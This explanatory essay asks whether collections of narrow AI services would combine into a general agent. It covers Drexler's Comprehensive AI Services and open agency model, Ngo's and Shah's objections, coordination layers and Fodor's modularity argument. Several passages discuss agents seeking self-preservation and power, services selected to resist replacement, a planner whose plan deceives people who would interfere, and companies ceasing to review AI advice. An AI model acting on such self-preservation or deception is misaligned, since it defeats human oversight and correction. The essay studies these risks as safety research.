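# Would collections of narrow AI services stay narrow or combine into a general agent?

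## What the question asks

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of the field's writing concerns a single powerful system that can do nearly anything a person can and acts in the world to reach its goals. Some proposals, including Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, instead describe a future in which many specialised AI systems each do a limited job. The appeal of that future depends on whether it would last. The specialised systems might stay narrow once people connect them, or they might combine into the general agent that the proposals were meant to avoid.

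A collection might contain three AI services. A calendar service finds a free slot or reports a clash. A flight-booking service takes two cities, some dates and a price limit, and returns a ticket. A medical-records service answers questions such as which prescriptions run out in June. All three are narrow. LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, defines an AI service as a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. The booking service finishes when it returns the ticket, and doesn't check whether the passenger boarded. A narrow task can still draw on broad knowledge. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the example of translation, which improves with knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering but still only turns one text into another. Narrow services that people can use together, like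 these three, form a bundle.

### Generality and agency

Generality is the ability to handle an open-ended range of tasks, including new ones. Agency is choosing actions over time to bring about a goal, and adjusting them when circumstances change. The calendar service has very little of either. Both come in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of the other.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates four AI systems on scales from 0 to 5. A Waymo self-driving car gets a 4 for both autonomy and goal complexity, because it plans a route, avoids obstacles and trades speed against safety without a driver. It gets a 2 for generality because it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chatbot without tools, gets a 3 for generality because it could translate, give advice and write code. It gets a 2 for autonomy because it needed a person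 to start each task and check the result. The scores are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgements, and the chatbot's 3 for goal complexity means it isn't a pure example of generality without complex goals. Still, the car scores higher than the chatbot on autonomy and goal complexity but lower on generality, so a system can have more of the first two properties without being more general.

General agency is generality and agency in the same system. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller has a picture of how actions lead to outcomes, chooses a plan because it leads to the desired outcome, and carries it out. Software that only writes an itinerary, however good it is, does not qualify because it does not carry out the plan.

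*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for a system to count as an agent: it generates actions in the direction of some objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts its behaviour when that relation changes. A thermostat fails because it has no model of what its heating does and its behaviour never changes. The definition requires autonomy only over means, so the objective can come from outside. A bundle of services could therefore become an agent without developing desires, if someone gave it an objective and it retained that objective and worked towards it. Here, "goals of its own" means goals that the system itself retains and acts on, whoever supplied them.

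### Four outcomes

If a company connected the three services and then added several hundred more, the bundle might stay narrow. Customers would have more services to choose from, but they would still select each one themselves and carry its result to the next.

The collection might instead become generally capable without having goals of its own. With enough services, including some that build new services on request, it could handle almost any task a customer brought. Work on each task would stop once the result was delivered, and any larger purpose the tasks served would be the customer's.

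The services might instead combine into a general agent. A customer could tell it to look after their health and travel for the year, and it would watch fares, move appointments and order repeat prescriptions, changing its approach when something went wrong.

Finally, one general model might replace the bundle. A general model is a single model, trained on broad data, that people can prompt or adapt for many tasks. It could read the calendar, compare the flights and interpret the medical records itself, and the old services would disappear or survive as databases that it consults. It would not necessarily be an agent, since it might only answer questions rather than manage the customer's affairs throughout the year. The replacement could also be partial. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that the most capable models cost too much for most tasks,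 and that specialised models may stay slightly cheaper even if the price of large models falls.

Safety proposals favour a bundle of services that stays narrow, or one that is capable without goals, because a general agent could come into conflict with its operators without any malice, merely by pursuing its goals well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that self-preservation helps with almost any other goal, since a system that is switched off achieves nothing. More control over its surroundings, including people, helps too.

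The argument needs both properties. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans towards a goal, but its model of the world covers only the board, so it cannot represent being switched off. A bundle of services that could answer any question about electricity supplies and off-switches, but had no goal, would have no reason to act on the answers. People could still misuse such systems to do a lot of harm. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* claims only that people could limit the harm more easily, because a system that does not seek power will not try to keep it when they intervene.

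A capable system without goals may be easy to turn into a general agent, though. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which recommends building AI without agency, describes how someone could undo that precaution by asking the system what to do next to reach a goal, doing it, reporting what happened, and asking again. This loop creates an agent without any change to the system itself.

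### What a coordination layer does

That loop is a simple coordination layer, meaning whatever makes separate parts work as one system. In *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, a 1994 survey covering companies, markets and computer systems, Malone and Crowston defined coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". Where activities do not depend on one another, there is nothing to coordinate. A calendar, a booking service and a set of medical records have no dependencies until somebody asks for something that involves all three, such as getting to a sister's wedding in Lisbon in June without running out of medication.

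Somebody or something now has to divide that request and decide which service receives each piece. This is *routing*. The date goes to the calendar, the fare to the booking service, and the prescription to the medical records. The next step is *combining information*. According to the records, the medicine has to stay cold, which rules out the cheap flight with an eleven-hour stopover. Ruling it out takes information from both the records service and the booking service. Then there may be *conflicts to settle*. For example, the only affordable direct flight leaves on Thursday, but the calendar has a meeting on Friday. Malone and Crowston list several ways to handle such competing claims, including fixed priorities, a manager's decision, and bidding. Any of these would work here, as would asking the customer.

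*Planning across steps* means ordering the work so that the customer sees a doctor before renewing the prescription, and renews it before flying. *Holding goals over time* matters when the airline cancels the flight in May. No service will look for another flight if each has finished its task, unless some part of the system still has the goal of getting the customer to the wedding. *Making new parts* means building or training a service for a task that none in the bundle can do, such as filling in a customs declaration the customer might need for the medicine.

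A coordination layer can do some of these jobs and leave the rest. Routing, combining information and making new parts mostly add to generality, because they widen the range of tasks a bundle can handle. Planning and holding goals add to agency. Settling conflicts could add to either, depending on whether the layer follows a fixed rule or picks the option that best serves a goal. The jobs a layer leaves undone often fall to a person. In a bundle that stays narrow, the customer does nearly all of them, and in one that is capable without goals, the customer still holds the goals. So it makes sense to ask who or what does each job in any collection of AI systems.

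Existing definitions cover only part of this list. Malone and Crowston's table of dependencies, which they did not mean to be exhaustive, includes assigning tasks, sharing resources, sequencing steps and selecting goals. It does not include keeping a selected goal until May or making new parts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define a coordination layer for teams of language models. The layer determines which agents exist, which may send messages to which, who decides, when they synchronise and how their outputs combine. It also leaves out lasting goals and new parts.

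They also warn against confusing coordination with access to information. A team of models may beat a single model because it coordinates well or because its members have seen more. If the company had given the booking service the medical records from the start, the service could have avoided the long stopover without coordination. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to isolate the effect of coordination on 100 prediction-market questions by changing only the arrangement and keeping the model, tools and prompt template constant. No difference between any two arrangements survived correction for multiple comparisons, so the experiment is more useful for its method than for its results.

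How much agency a system has depends on what its parts do, not just on how many there are. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Commission for definitions that equate agentic AI with several agents under a coordinator. One model with a bank card and a loop that acts and checks the result may have a lot of agency in the world, while a dozen models that pass messages to one another without tools or such a loop may have very little.

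### Requirement and emergence

People discussing this subject often conflate two questions. The first is what coordination general agency requires, and in particular whether routing and shared information would be enough or something must hold a goal on behalf of the whole. The second is whether that coordination would appear without anyone intending it. Someone could know exactly what coordination is required and still not know whether a bundle of commercial services would develop it by accident.

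*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* allows that a system which plans towards goals might consist of many smaller systems that do no such planning. This means we can't assume that a system is harmless because its parts are, but it doesn't show that harmless parts tend to combine in this way. Drexler argues that even a set of rational agents need not behave as one agent, but adds that the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour "must be a real concern". These claims are consistent because the first doesn't establish how often a set of agents would behave as one.

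The travel bundle could become an agent gradually. The company might add a feature that rebooks customers when their flights are cancelled, then a memory of their plans so they don't have to repeat themselves, then the ability to spend up to a few hundred dollars without asking. Each change appeals to customers because it is convenient, but by the end the software holds goals that the customers used to hold, even though nobody at the company decided to build an agent.

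Tomašev and colleagues describe a larger version, which they call patchwork AGI, in which general capability first appears in a network of AI agents, none of which has it alone. It could develop slowly as the network gains skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, a model that divides up tasks and assembles the results. It could conceivably also emerge without a central orchestrator, they think. They worry more about this happening unplanned than about a deliberate project, because the people running a project could include safeguards, whereas general capability that emerged unplanned might go unrecognised. They offer this as a hypothesis about future networks, and one to prepare for.

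Coordination can arise without planning, as it does in markets. Malone and Crowston point out that local dealings between buyers and sellers can allocate resources coherently with no central controller. In the terms used above, prices route work and settle conflicts. But a wheat market that feeds a city does not have that as its goal, and it will not look for another way to feed the city if the trade becomes unprofitable. So evidence that coordination, or even general capability, arises unplanned is not yet evidence that agency does. Miehling and colleagues make the stronger claim that a whole system can gain agency from the interaction of much simpler agents. However, their simpler agents are language models with tools, already working on a task that a human has set, which puts them much closer to agency than a calendar service is.

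### Why human minds come into it

People are the clearest example of general agents, and philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether the human mind is a bundle of specialised parts. Fodor argued that general thinking is not modular, meaning that it is not done by specialised parts closed off from one another. Defenders of massive modularity hold that specialised parts make up all or most of the mind, including whatever does the reasoning and planning. If Fodor was right about minds and the point carries over to software, adding more closed-off services to a bundle would never by itself produce general thought. If the defenders of massive modularity are right, a general agent can consist of specialised parts and whatever joins them, so the connections between services need watching.

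The comparison between brains and software may fail because the two develop under different constraints. Defenders of massive modularity have argued that evolution could build a complex mind only from parts it could alter one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) reports the objection that constraints on how brains develop seem to rule out changing the size of one brain area independently of the others. A software company, by contrast, can replace its booking service overnight without changing its calendar. It can also copy a finished system at almost no cost, or replace its specialised services with one large model if that is cheaper. Drexler adds that an animal has to survive and act in the world, while an engineered system doesn't have to do either.

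Despite these differences, human minds can help show which kinds of coordination general agency requires, since people have it and researchers can study how. They are a much poorer guide to whether general agency would emerge unplanned in software, because natural selection favoured animals that acted to keep themselves alive, whereas customers of a flight-booking service select for cheap tickets.

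## Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* as a series of shared documents between 2016 and 2018. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published them as a single report in January 2019. Drexler uses the term "AGI agent" for a single agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself, and argues that people could have all of its useful abilities without building it. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), is a collection of services that can cover any task because one of them builds new services. In his view, the collection becomes generally capable without having goals of its own. He presents CAIS partly as a description of where AI development was already heading and partly as advice.

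In issue 441 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT existed, that people would first encounter powerful AI as many improving services rather than one inscrutable agent. This concerns only how powerful AI arrives, and the services could still combine later.

### Services that build other services

In a 2018 talk, Drexler argued that researchers no longer had to guess about advanced AI from what they knew of human thinking, because they could study the systems they had already built. Developers gather data, train a model, test it and release it, and the released product usually does none of these things itself. A translation service, for example, is trained before release and can stay exactly the same through a billion translations. Drexler therefore treats learning and performing as separate abilities, though they seem to belong together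 because people do both with the same brain.

Keeping development separate from use helps with both testing and learning. Testers can examine a fixed product thoroughly, and customers then receive the same system that passed the tests. Self-driving cars can send their records to one development centre, which learns from millions of miles of driving a day, whereas a car that learned alone would have only its own trips to learn from.

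AI could also take over the development work. If AI will eventually automate every kind of human task, that includes the parts of AI research that people still do. Progress could then become very fast without any system rewriting itself. One service would suggest designs, others would train and test them, and the result would be a new service for somebody else to use. Development services would themselves come from development services, but this is a loop and not an infinite regress, much as factories use machine tools to make machine tools.

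Drexler also argues that optimisation would keep each service narrow. Engineers who optimise hard for one purpose give up others, which is why a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, if developers reward a translation service for good translations and penalise it for the computing time it uses, any effort it spends on something else counts against it, so more optimisation tightens its focus. This holds only if the task is limited in time and scope and developers penalise resource use and side effects. The task of maximising a company's profits has no such limits, so optimising a service harder for it would not make the service narrower.

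### Matching tasks to services

With a million AI services, customers would need a way to find the right one, and Drexler proposes a technique that was already common in machine learning. Neural networks represent a sentence, a picture or a product as a vector, a list of numbers that marks a position in a space. Training places similar things close together. Drexler suggests putting tasks and services into one shared space, so that a request lands near the services that can handle it. Each service covers a region of the space, and broader services cover larger regions. An uncovered region represents tasks that nobody has built a service for yet.

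The vector for a task would record the abilities it calls for (vision, planning or language), its subject, the kind of output the customer needs, and constraints such as required speed or use in a safety-critical setting. Developers would train the components that request services together with those that provide them, so that both used the vector space the same way.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a task vector t and a service vector s, it is

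cos(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| × |s|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Suppose the travel company's space has only four dimensions, which roughly stand for scheduling, travel, medicine and paperwork. The calendar service is at (3, 1, 0, 0), the booking service at (1, 3, 0, 0) and the records service at (0, 0, 3, 1). A customer asks for a direct flight to Lisbon on a certain date, and this request is at (1, 2, 0, 0). For the booking service, the top of the fraction is 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 and the lengths are √5 and √10, so the similarity is 7/√50, or 0.99. The company sends a request to a service only if the similarity is at least 0.8, so this one goes to the booking service.

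| Request | Calendar | Booking | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight to Lisbon (1, 2, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Customs declaration for medicine (0, 2, 1, 4) | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Whole wedding trip, with medication (2, 2, 2, 1) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The customs declaration falls in a gap. Drexler's solution is a second space behind the first, containing services that make other services. In that space, the same request might score 0.97 with a trainer of form-filling models at (0, 1, 0, 3), and only 0.28 with a trainer of scheduling tools at (3, 0, 0, 1). The form-filling trainer collects examples, trains a customs service and places it in the original space at, say, (0, 2, 1, 3). The first customer has to wait for the training, and somebody has to pay for it, but the next person with the same request immediately gets a match of 0.99. If no trainer is close enough, the request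 goes to slower and more expensive services that do AI research, such as searching for new network designs or training methods.

The wedding trip is a harder case because no service reaches 0.8, although the three together could handle most of the request. The scores alone don't show whether a request needs a new service or should be split among the existing ones. If the company treated the trip as a gap, it would train a wedding-trip service, which would be a step towards one system that does everything. Drexler expects some services to specialise in coordinating others, and high-level services to work mostly by delegating. He sketches the stages of engineering design, based on how human engineers organise it, but vector matching alone would not produce that breakdown.

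The matching part, at least, had good evidence behind it by 2019. Drexler cites the online retailer Alibaba, which used this kind of search to recommend products from among billions. He also describes a 2017 translation network in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few small "expert" networks out of thousands. People designed the routing mechanism, but the experts all started with the same design and specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects. Real spaces have tens to thousands of dimensions, and two random vectors in them nearly always score close to 0, so a cut-off much lower than 0.8 might work. Drexler thinks the picture of tiles and gaps would be useful even if another matching method worked better than vectors.

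### Why the whole need not be an agent

One common argument in AI safety infers agency from competence. It assumes that a competent system makes consistent choices. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet a few conditions of consistency acts as if they have a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and pick the option with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If a system's utility function covered the future of the whole world, the system would have reason to seek power.

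Drexler accepts the theorem but thinks very little follows from it. A system meets the conditions if it never does anything, if it ranks all outcomes equally, or if it acts only once, since a single choice can't be inconsistent with itself. A translation service isn't much more of an agent than these systems, however much knowledge it contains. Some utility function fits its behaviour, but that function may cover only the quality of the current translation.

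Even if every service does maximise something, there is no standard way to add up their utilities. Suppose the booking service gives the Thursday flight a utility of 3 and the Saturday flight 1, while the calendar service gives them 1 and 2. Thursday has the higher total, 4 to 3. But a utility function has no natural scale, so the calendar service would behave the same if its numbers were 10 and 20, and then Saturday would have the higher total, 21 to 13. The services' utility functions therefore don't determine one for the group. Whoever connects the services can still choose a weighting, and a coordinator that applied it consistently would be maximising a single utility function.

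Drexler also points out that a customer can ask one service for a proposal and a rival service for criticism of it. This wouldn't work if all the services were one agent with a single interest. Separate services could defeat the arrangement by colluding, but services that are fixed functions can't negotiate with one another or adapt to one another's purposes. In a reply collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler adds that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among people, and that developers can make AI systems diverse so that cooperation between them fails. Someone has to maintain these protections, and a company would lose most of them if it saved money by running all its services on copies of one model with a shared memory.

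Drexler's economic argument is that people pay for results, such as a driven car or a designed spacecraft, and no single result requires every ability. Someone who already had a full range of services would gain little from an AGI agent. Specialisation is also efficient. Organic chemists and customer-relations managers learn mostly different things and seldom need each other's knowledge, so companies train and employ them separately. Drexler expects AI to follow the same pattern, and argues that a single system that did both jobs would need the same division internally, where nobody could see it. This is a good argument that capable AI will have specialised parts, but a weak one that the whole will lack goals, because a company also consists of specialists and can pursue a goal for decades. Drexler himself expects organisations that use AI services to seek resources and power.

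So it matters who directs the services, and Drexler expects people to keep directing them. He grants that AI will take over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading. But strategy can be decided more slowly. The United States revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy calls for a very fast response. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could scan the list and pick one by instinct. Letting the system choose would add risk for little benefit, so he thinks senior decision-makers will keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

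### What Drexler concedes

Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a system that behaves like a single general agent. They could also ask the development services to build one, and he thinks somebody will do so unless others actively prevent it. CAIS would make this easier because it would supply the necessary technology. He thinks it is possible or even likely that people will build highly adaptive systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and he considers these especially hard to deal with.

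Agent-like behaviour could also appear without anyone intending it. Services that attract users and investment spread while others disappear, so something like natural selection acts on them. Over time, this could favour systems that hold on to resources or resist replacement. Drexler compares such tendencies to tropisms, such as a plant's bending towards light, and distinguishes them from an agent's will, but they could still make a system hard to shut down.

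Drexler finds "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, or between agents and non-agents in general. His other arguments show that a large and capable collection of services need not be an agent, but without such a line they don't give its operators a way to tell when it has become one. He asks for more research on the conditions under which agent-like behaviour emerges.

Drexler does predict that dangerous agents would appear in a world that already had very capable services for security and advice, which people could use to contain the agents. Wei Dai, an AI safety researcher, asked in 2019 where the time to prepare would come from, since somebody could connect the services into an agent as soon as they existed. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, who had written a widely read summary of the report, tried to answer for Drexler by suggesting that very long-term planning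 might be among the last things that AI developers learn to build. That would provide some time, but Dai pointed out that Drexler doesn't make this argument.

### Could services compete with a unified system?

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, set out the fullest early objections after several months of conversations with Drexler. Ngo agrees that services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do everything. For example, a model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. His main objection is that if the services are powerful, it is hard to ensure that each one is safe, but if they are weak, it is hard to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent.

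Drexler later responded to a very similar dilemma: either services lack what is essential to intelligence, or they have so much of it that a single service raises the whole safety problem again. He said his model never required limited intelligence. Services can be as capable as anyone likes, he argued, because safety comes from how people arrange them and from how hard it is for them to collude. This addresses the problem of weak services but makes safety depend heavily on the arrangement.

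Ngo doubts that many complex tasks divide neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations and essays, changed as he wrote, and drew on a wide range of background knowledge. He doesn't see how one service could hold that understanding and pass it to another that writes essays. Fodor called this kind of reasoning isotropic, because any known fact may be relevant to it. Ngo accepts that an advanced AI might well have modules, but he objects to the requirement that people specify, or even understand, what each module does. Without that requirement, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and a collection of such services would be as dangerous as any other agent. He points out that developers were already getting better results by training one network from input to output than by designing the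 stages themselves.

In emails that Shah published with permission, Drexler replied that broad ability involves many different tasks and so can't come from training on any one of them. Celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct connections, and he thinks this is because of the subjects themselves, not human limitations. Where services need to work closely, they could exchange vectors that people can't read, or developers could train them jointly. Shah pointed out that joining services more closely makes it harder to see what each one knows and removes the safety advantages of keeping them separate.

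For any particular task, Shah expects a single integrated system to beat a modular collection once it has enough data, computing power and size, although the collection may cope better with unfamiliar situations. Harder tasks need more of all three, so at any given time modular systems would do the most difficult work. Integrated systems would later take over that work while people built new collections for even harder tasks, and general models would gradually displace services. Shah still finds it plausible that an integrated system would specialise in bounded tasks and never search for long-term plans. He is less reassured by the separation between learning and use, because a finished system may still be able to plan. It could prepare something harmful by reading textbooks, and nobody would see any failed attempts beforehand.

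Ngo also objects that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, combining them in one system would be more efficient, and it would be better still if that system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. He thinks such a system would no longer be a service but the general system that people were worried about. In the 2019 report, development services handle the quick learning of new tasks, filling gaps by training new systems.

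Later developments supported Ngo on this point. In 2023, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that language models had shown how one general technology could provide many. He accepted that this "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that an AGI agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services, and that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. He replied that developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts, so a general ability can support a narrow role. The tasks would still be bounded, as in CAIS, but the same model might now handle the customer's calendar, flights and prescriptions.

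Another reason Ngo gives to expect agents is that humans, the only known example of general intelligence, acquired it by acting freely in the world, so AI developers may succeed by training agents in a similar way. Drexler had argued that people could put skills learned this way to bounded uses, and in 2023 he added that language models had learned a great deal about the world mostly without acting in it. Ngo also expects researchers to favour agents because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals. Drexler agrees that people have this bias but considers it a bad reason to risk building agents.

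Ngo thinks unified agents would eventually overtake services, even if services came first, because agents would be more efficient and would try harder to improve themselves. He therefore wants technical researchers to keep focusing on agents, though he is less sure of this. Research on the larger danger can reduce risk more even when it makes less relative progress. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes 4.5.

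### The overseer and the people in charge

Even if developers built a large set of effective, bounded services, someone or something would still have to combine them for each new task. Ngo argues that an overseer service trained to do this would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning ability. Its training would probably have to reward results over very long periods, because it would carry out complicated plans and monitor their progress. Such an overseer might well develop goals, and it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether an overseer made of separate services could compete with a single system, which is the earlier dispute about dividing tasks.

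Shah and Dai discussed a pair of services, one that thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and another that carries out the plan's next step. Both are bounded, and Shah at first thought the pair would not seek power or try to protect itself. Dai asked what would stop the planner, when told to cure cancer, from writing a plan that included deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah agreed that he had been wrong. The dangerous aims would be in the plan and not in either service. He thought this would make them easier for people to catch, though he couldn't say exactly why. One reason is that a person can read a plan passed between two services. This helps only if somebody reads the plan and can recognise a bad one.

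Ngo expects companies to stop reading their AI systems' advice before acting on it. If a chief executive can't improve on one system's strategic advice, or on how another system carries it out, the company no longer needs a chief executive. Narrow systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and acts, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. The essayist Gwern Branwen had made the related argument that AI tools tend to turn into agents. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this merger would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than the other threats under discussion.

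Drexler's argument about strategic decisions is only a partial answer. It is plausible for heads of government, who have power and every reason to keep it, but less so for small-business owners or for customers who routinely accept the top suggestion. These people may voluntarily stop making decisions simply to save time. A rival who had already stopped would also act faster, which matters in any business where strategy and tactics are hard to tell apart.

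### Open agencies

In February 2023 Drexler published a revised design, the open agency model, which splits up the overseer's work. People supply a goal as a prompt, as they would with an image generator. Several generative models propose different plans, other models criticise and compare them, and people use these assessments to choose a plan. Separate systems then carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while monitors report on progress so that people can revise the plan. A model that treats goals as prompts has no goal to defend when someone changes the prompt. The plan also can't remain hidden inside the planner, because other systems have to act on it.

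Drexler adds that a large and arbitrarily capable model could fill any or all of the roles. This is a considerable change from 2019, when much of the safety was supposed to come from services that were good at only one thing. A general model that both writes and criticises travel plans is narrow only because people limit its tasks and access, and it would still have its general ability if someone removed those limits.

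Drexler thinks the open agency model fits current practice better than the task space of 2019, because organisations tend to delegate in stable patterns rather than look for the nearest service each time. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026) points out that systems with many components have become dominant and that orchestration has become central to AI. He compares the arrangement to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, where no one person understood everything and no unified agent was in control. The example shows that an organisation can do difficult things while people direct it. But those institutions also pursued a goal for years, through many changes of staff, which shows that divided roles can serve one lasting purpose well.

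In 2023, Drexler forecast that the most versatile services would interpret what people want, coordinate other models, and develop into the "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents", meaning agents that do what people intend. He thought they would still be safer than a unitary agent, because their goals would be bounded and spread across many parts, and because people could inspect and correct them more easily. So a good collection of services would differ from a general agent mostly in how people could control it, and much less in what it could do.

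### What remains for people to do

Of the six jobs of a coordination layer, Drexler describes routing and making new parts in the most detail. Matching in a task space handles routing, and service-building services make new parts based on what people say they want built. He says much less about combining information. The methods he mentions, shared vectors and joint training, could work, but as Shah noted, they make the services harder to tell apart. The open agency model has a clear procedure for planning across steps, in which AI systems write the plans and people approve them. Rival proposals and critics reveal conflicts, and models that predict human approval can remove the worst options, but a person makes the final decision.

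In both versions, people hold the long-term goals. The system described in *Reframing Superintelligence* has no component designed to keep pursuing a goal after its task ends, which is the main reason to think the whole would not be an agent. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an otherwise admiring guide to his work, points out that Drexler says little about when people would want to hand long-term goals over to AI.

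When the airline cancels the flight to Lisbon in May, an open agency could cope well. A monitor whose bounded task is to check the booking until the day of travel reports the cancellation. Planning models suggest other flights, a critic model flags one whose stopover is too long for the medicine, and the customer chooses. But this requires the system to store the purpose of the trip, keep checking whether the trip will still happen, and have a rule for requesting new plans if it won't. The customer supplies only the final choice. If the company added a setting that automatically accepted the best-rated plan, the same bounded parts would pursue the customer's goal until June without further input from the customer.

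## Fodor's argument that general thinking is not modular

Ngo's doubt about dividing complex tasks among services resembles an older argument about people, made by the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor believed that thinking is a kind of computation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains that, on his view, the mind computes with internal representations structured much like sentences. He also believed that some parts of the mind, such as those that handle vision and speech, are specialised and closed off from the rest. But he argued that general thinking could not work that way, and later that it might not be computation of any familiar kind.

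### What Fodor meant by a module

Fodor called the closed-off parts modules. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), a summary of his best-known book, he compares a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. Encapsulation means that a module can use only its current input and its database, even if something else the person knows would help.

The Müller-Lyer illusion is the standard example. Two lines are the same length, but the one with backward arrowheads at its ends looks longer than the one with ordinary arrowheads. It still looks longer after you measure both lines and know they are equal, because your visual system can't use that knowledge. Wanting the illusion to disappear doesn't help either.

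Fodor thought that psychologists had confused how complex a process is with how much information it can use. A reflex is simple and closed to what the person knows. If a trusted friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, however sure you are that the friend would never hurt you. Choosing a chess move is complex and open, since it depends on what the player knows about the game and the opponent, and on whether the player is trying to win. Perception is complex but closed. The visual system needs a lot of inference to work out the shape of a room from very incomplete data, but it draws on only a little of what the person knows.

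Software can have the same combination. A flight-booking service might run on an enormous model and search millions of fares cleverly, but it is still encapsulated if it receives only two cities, some dates and a price limit.

Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) treats modularity as a matter of degree and encapsulation as perhaps its most important aspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight other marks. A module deals with a narrow subject, runs automatically, works quickly and gives fairly simple outputs, and its intermediate steps are not accessible to consciousness. It has a fixed place in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. A system needs most of these marks to count as modular. Several follow partly from encapsulation. For example, a process that consults less information can finish sooner.

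Fodor saw a good reason for animals' senses to be closed off from their beliefs and wishes: "Prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals." Slower systems can correct errors in perception later.

Critics have questioned whether even perception is closed. In one experiment described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, listeners heard a sentence with a sound missing, either "The *eel is on the axle" or "The *eel is on the orange". They heard "wheel" in the first and "peel" in the second, so the meaning of the sentence seems to have affected what they heard. Defenders reply that many such effects come from judgement or attention rather than perception itself. For example, people who throw a heavy ball at a target estimate that the target is farther away, but the effect vanished when experimenters told them to report only how far away it looked. This dispute matters for Fodor's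 account of the senses but much less for his argument about thinking, which could be right even if nothing in the mind were a module.

### The argument of 1983

Fodor used "central systems" for the processes that take in the results of perception, settle what the person believes, and make plans. With the comparison to science spelled out, his argument that they are not modular runs as follows:

1. Central systems settle what a person believes by weighing evidence.
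2. Settling beliefs is like confirming a hypothesis in science.
3. Scientific confirmation is isotropic: any known fact may turn out to be relevant to any hypothesis.
4. Scientific confirmation is also Quinean: how well the evidence supports a hypothesis depends on properties of the whole body of belief, such as its simplicity.
5. An encapsulated system can't reason in either of these ways, because it can't reach most of what the person knows.
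6. Modules are encapsulated.
7. So central systems are not modular.

Fodor illustrates isotropy by saying that botany constrains astronomy in principle, "if only we could think of ways to make them connect". In a real case, the physics of the Sun bore on the theory of evolution, though no biologist studying species would have listed it as relevant evidence. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the energy sources then known that the Sun was too young for evolution to have had the time Darwin thought it needed.

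The other term comes from W. V. Quine, the philosopher who argued that beliefs are tested against evidence together, not one at a time. Suppose the customer's medical records show two prescriptions for the same drug. Either someone entered one prescription twice or the doctor raised the dose. Which explanation is simpler depends on what else the customer believes about the doctor, the pharmacy and the illness.

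Quinean reasoning is harder for a closed system to imitate than isotropic reasoning. If a module could query other modules for one fact at a time, it might eventually find the relevant one. But no module's database records how simple a whole body of belief is, so a module couldn't get that information by querying the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers three ways to avoid Fodor's conclusion. The first is to deny that central processes are global, meaning that they depend on the whole body of belief. This is hard because the argument requires only that they be fairly global. The second is to deny that global processes need open access, but that seems close to a contradiction. The third is to drop encapsulation from the definition of a module, as later defenders of massive modularity did. The argument doesn't apply to their modules, but these modules are also much less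 like the closed services in a bundle.

### A blood clot and a flight

In April, a scan finds a blood clot in the leg of the customer who is going to the wedding in Lisbon, and the doctor adds it to the customer's medical records. Sitting still for hours can raise the risk of another clot, so the customer should ask the doctor before flying and may need a later flight or an aisle seat. A friend who knew about both the clot and the wedding might think of this at once.

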